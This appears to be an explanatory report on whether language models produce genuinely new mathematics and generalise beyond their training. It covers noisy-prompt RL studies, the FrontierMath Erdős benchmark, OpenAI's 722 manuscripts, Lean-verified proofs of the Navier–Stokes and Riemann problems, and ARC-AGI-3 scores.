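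This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though that evidence is mostly about new combinations. Finding an unfamiliar plan may be a separate obstacle. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a study in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew how to plan, while weak planning created a "coverage wall" on newer problems. The next section covers whether recent models have got past that wall in research mathematics.

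### Noisy problems after training

Better scores on clean problems don't guarantee that a model can handle distractions. *Large Language Models Reasoning Abilities Under Non-Ideal Conditions After RL-Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 study of noisy prompts, used GRPO to train three language models and one model that also reads images. People added noise to mathematics problems without changing their meaning. Some versions had stray symbols in the question, and others began with irrelevant text, such as news or a weather report.

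On clean problems, training helped every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which got worse. Stray symbols clearly lowered the trained models' accuracy, especially Mistral-Small-24B's. Irrelevant text hurt only Mistral, although the paper's abstract reports a significant decline in all its difficult conditions. Irrelevant text such as a weather report is easier to ignore than the five small kiwis in the earlier school problem, because it has nothing to do with the quantities in the question.

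The third condition used multiple-choice questions and told the models to analyse every option before answering. All the trained models did worse with this instruction, but training them to answer this way restored their accuracy. The 700-token limit on answers may have contributed to the drop, since analysing every option takes more text.

Worked examples that showed how to ignore the noise also helped in some cases. Qwen3-14B did better when the example appeared only in the test prompt than when it was also included in training. Llama benefited only when the example appeared in both.

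The study can't show whether reinforcement learning made the models more fragile, because before that training it tested them only on problems without stray symbols. Stray symbols may have reduced their accuracy just as much then.

Training can also tie an ability to a format. In a deliberately simple experiment, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* found that reinforcement learning under one formatting tag can ruin performance on the same questions under another tag.

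## Have models produced proofs and solutions that did not exist before?

In 2026, language models proved and disproved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, and computers have checked every step of many of these proofs. This is the best evidence so far that models can find solutions that were not in their training data. It is weaker evidence about how often they can do so, how much people helped, and how much of each argument is new.

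The computer checks use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Barring a bug in Lean, if it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Why an open problem is a strong test

If nobody has solved a problem, no training document can contain its solution. Tests that use invented words or freshly generated puzzles lack this guarantee, because the method for solving them is usually well known. But results on open problems can still be misleading in at least four ways.

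Someone may already have solved a problem that is listed as open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. The problems were listed as open because Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can produce a new proof.

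A model may solve a new problem by making a small change to a published solution to a similar one. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and could be solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a known solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can count as real research.

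People may also have steered the model. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Unless the researchers publish their prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the decisive idea came from a person or the model.

Finally, a company may announce its successes but not its failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented ten results from a version of its model Astra. OpenAI said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't report how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The missing number affects estimates of the model's success rate, but not whether the proofs are valid.

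Another approach is to test models on problems whose solutions exist but have never appeared in print or online. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed such problems from their own research. In its second round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one AI solution for 7 of the 10 problems. These problems are known to be solvable, but they may be too easy to challenge the best systems.

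### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that deals with most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for difficult and important ones. Each solution had to be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or false. The model had no human help or internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

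A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI ran further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. The benchmark run cost about $20,000.

| Problem | What Erdős asked, roughly | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
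|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours even if it is as close as we like to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Does the number of primes dividing the sums of pairs from n whole numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
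| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the largest number of links that avoids some two-colourable pattern grow like nᵅ, for every fraction α from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Ten of Astra's 14 successes came from problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time, while all 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. The 3% success rate is therefore an average across very different problems, a few of which Astra can solve reliably and most of which it couldn't solve at these budgets.

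Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs for problem 126 contain three distinct arguments. This counts against the idea that Astra had memorised an overlooked paper, since it would need to have memorised three such papers.

The score probably understates what the models can do in mathematics, because they had to find their arguments and also translate them into Lean. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly distance 1 apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

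According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from a single release by OpenAI. No model that Epoch AI has evaluated has a published knowledge cutoff later than June, before the first of these solutions appeared. Later models will be harder to test because their training data may include the proofs.

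### What was new in one of the proofs?

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some joined by lines (edges). A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices.

With 90 vertices, for example, more than 360 edges should guarantee every tree with ten vertices. Exactly 360 are not enough, because we can divide the vertices into ten groups of nine and join every pair within each group. This gives 360 edges, but no group has room for a ten-vertex tree. An easy argument shows that more than 720 edges are enough. The hard part was closing the gap between 360 and 720, which mathematicians had managed only in special cases.

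Astra's proof, as Adamczewski and Bloom summarise it, counts certain orderings of the vertices. The idea is easier to follow in terms of averages. Choose one vertex of the tree as its root. Then:

1. Shuffle the graph's vertices and reveal them one at a time. Whenever a neighbour of the first vertex appears, check whether the vertices revealed so far contain the tree, with its root at the first vertex. If they don't, count a miss.
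2. Prove that the average number of misses, over all possible shuffles, is at most k − 2.
3. If the graph doesn't contain the tree, every neighbour of the first vertex is a miss. In a graph with m edges, a vertex has 2m/n neighbours on average, so 2m/n is at most k − 2. Any graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must therefore contain the tree.

Step 2 is obvious if the tree is a star, with the root joined to k − 1 other vertices. The star is complete as soon as k − 1 neighbours have appeared, so there are at most k − 2 misses. For other trees, we can use induction, which means deriving the result for each tree from the result for smaller ones:

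- **Two vertices.** The first neighbour completes the tree, so there are no misses.
- **One branch at the root.** Removing the root leaves a tree with k − 1 vertices. For each miss, swap the first vertex with the neighbour that has just appeared. The smaller tree can't already have been present at the new first vertex, because adding the old one would have completed the larger tree. The larger tree therefore has at most one more miss per shuffle, on average, than the smaller one, which gives (k − 3) + 1 = k − 2.
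- **Several branches at the root.** Split the tree at the root into two trees with k₁ and k₂ vertices, where k₁ + k₂ = k + 1. Finding the first tree uses up at most (k₁ − 2) + 1 neighbours on average. Then look for the second tree among the vertices not yet revealed. To see that this adds at most k₂ − 2 misses on average, move the vertices already used, except the first, to the end of the shuffle in reverse order. Different shuffles stay different, so the result for the smaller tree applies. The total is again k − 2.

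Counting the same thing in two ways, averaging over random orderings and building trees up from smaller trees are all standard techniques. The choice of what to count seems to be new. The proof defines a miss so that the limit for small trees gives exactly the right limit for larger ones, without losing a factor of two.

The proof is therefore a composition shift, but it was much harder than shifting letters twice because the model had to find the right combination among a vast number of useless ones. Experts may still find a close precursor. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed can solve even famous problems.

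### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they are grouped into 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the model was prompted to resolve the problem even if it was open.

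If each family corresponds to one problem, the success rate is about 9%. This figure is rough because OpenAI chose the problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published only the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

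Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The results without Lean proofs are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated the argument of one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also corrected other manuscripts whose flaws had undermined their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

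Mathematicians disagree about the quality of the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited earlier work better than others did. The mathematician Melissa Lee reports in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A badly written paper can still contain a correct proof, but it is much harder to judge what is new in it.

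At least one of the results looks far too large to be a minor variation. The model produced a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a certain strip of the plane. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved this would win a Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40. However, this result was one of the exceptions to the fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up.

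Some of the other problems were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. If so, these problems may have been "open" only because nobody had tried to solve them. Their solutions would still be absent from the training data, but they wouldn't show that the model had succeeded where experts had failed.

### Checked by computer, but not yet understood

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, some 10,000 agents worked on the solution for about 88 hours.

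The solution came with a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result therefore looks likely to be correct, but readers can't rely on the paper to explain why.

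It is also the weakest of these cases as evidence that a model produced something it had not been given. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. If the allegation were true, searching the published literature would not show what the model had been given.

In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states where all the important zeros of the zeta function lie. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Several independent programs accepted it, and two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement already in Lean's mathematical library, which experts had vetted, so there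 is very little doubt that the proof is correct. A team at Anthropic has since cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

It is much less clear how much of the idea came from the model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the argument adapts Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in its parts of the argument. So the proof had a close analogue and a human guide, but neither would have been enough, since otherwise someone would presumably have proved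 the hypothesis long ago.

Sceptics now have little reason to argue that models can only repeat solutions they were trained on. Their better arguments are about what remains for people to do. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Ana Caraiani calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. Nearly every human proof also rests on such structures, so this doesn't show that the model's contribution wasn't new. It does leave open whether models can invent such structures.

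Another argument is that solving problems is the easier part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right statements much harder than proving them. Their benchmark can't test whether models can discover such statements, because it supplies them. People may also not understand the proofs. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, is excited about the Riemann proof but notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, hasn't decided whether to pay.

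### Unfamiliar environments and two very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model much less to draw on than an Erdős problem, where it can use a century of related mathematics. The benchmark consists of small interactive environments, designed to be unfamiliar, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own context management. Context management determines what the model keeps from earlier in a long session.

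The 37-point gap is larger than most rewording effects in recent models, but style isn't the only thing that changed. If a player discovers on move 10 that touching a red square ends the game, but that discovery is gone from the context by move 200, the player has to make it again. Liang and colleagues' models similarly lost needed information when their written steps no longer listed the remaining operations.

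The higher score therefore suggests that Astra could work out nearly all of these unfamiliar rules, and that many of its failures on the standard harness came from losing track of what it had learned. But the 99.9% measures the model and the software together. The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies because they all use the same harness.

How far the higher score generalises depends on whether OpenAI's context management helps with long tasks in general or happens to suit this test. Researchers could find out by running the software, unchanged, on environments made after its release. They could also connect it to other companies' models. If those models improved just as much, the standard harness would be lowering all of their scores, and the low scores would be weaker evidence of how well models cope with unfamiliar rules.
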